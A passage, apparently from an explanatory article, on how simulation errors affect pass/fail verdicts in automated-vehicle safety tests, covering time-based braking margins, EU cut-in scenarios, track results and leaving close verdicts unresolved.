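If the three errors are independent, they rarely all widen the gap at once, and combining them statistically lowers the gaps to about 1.2, 3.1 and 7.7 metres. A fixed margin in metres would be too small at high speeds or too large at low ones. A margin in time varies much less with speed, so an evaluator could require the vehicle to start braking 0.3 or 0.4 seconds before the last moment at which braking would avoid contact.

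The margin is hardest to meet where the rules already require nearly everything the vehicle can do. In a cut-in at the EU's limit, with a closing speed of 60 km/h, a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² after the assumed delays only just avoids contact. To pass the test in simulation with room for all three errors, it would have to brake at about 7.4 m/s². That may be possible on a dry road but not on a wet one.

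The track results suggest that real errors can be larger than these. A margin that covered the 3.9-metre error would require more than 6.4 metres between centres in simulation, and all seven versions chosen for the track would fail, including the two that Fremont and colleagues had picked as robustly safe. Some of that error came from starting the dummy by hand, so a better-controlled test would probably justify a smaller margin, but no margin of this kind covers cases where the detector misses the pedestrian altogether.

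Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that a verdict may remain unresolved when plausible errors could change it. In the 30 km/h cut-in, a run that ends 10 metres from the other car would pass. A run that ends 1.7 metres away falls inside the 2-metre margin, so the engineers would have to improve the model or repeat that cut-in on a track before calling it a pass.
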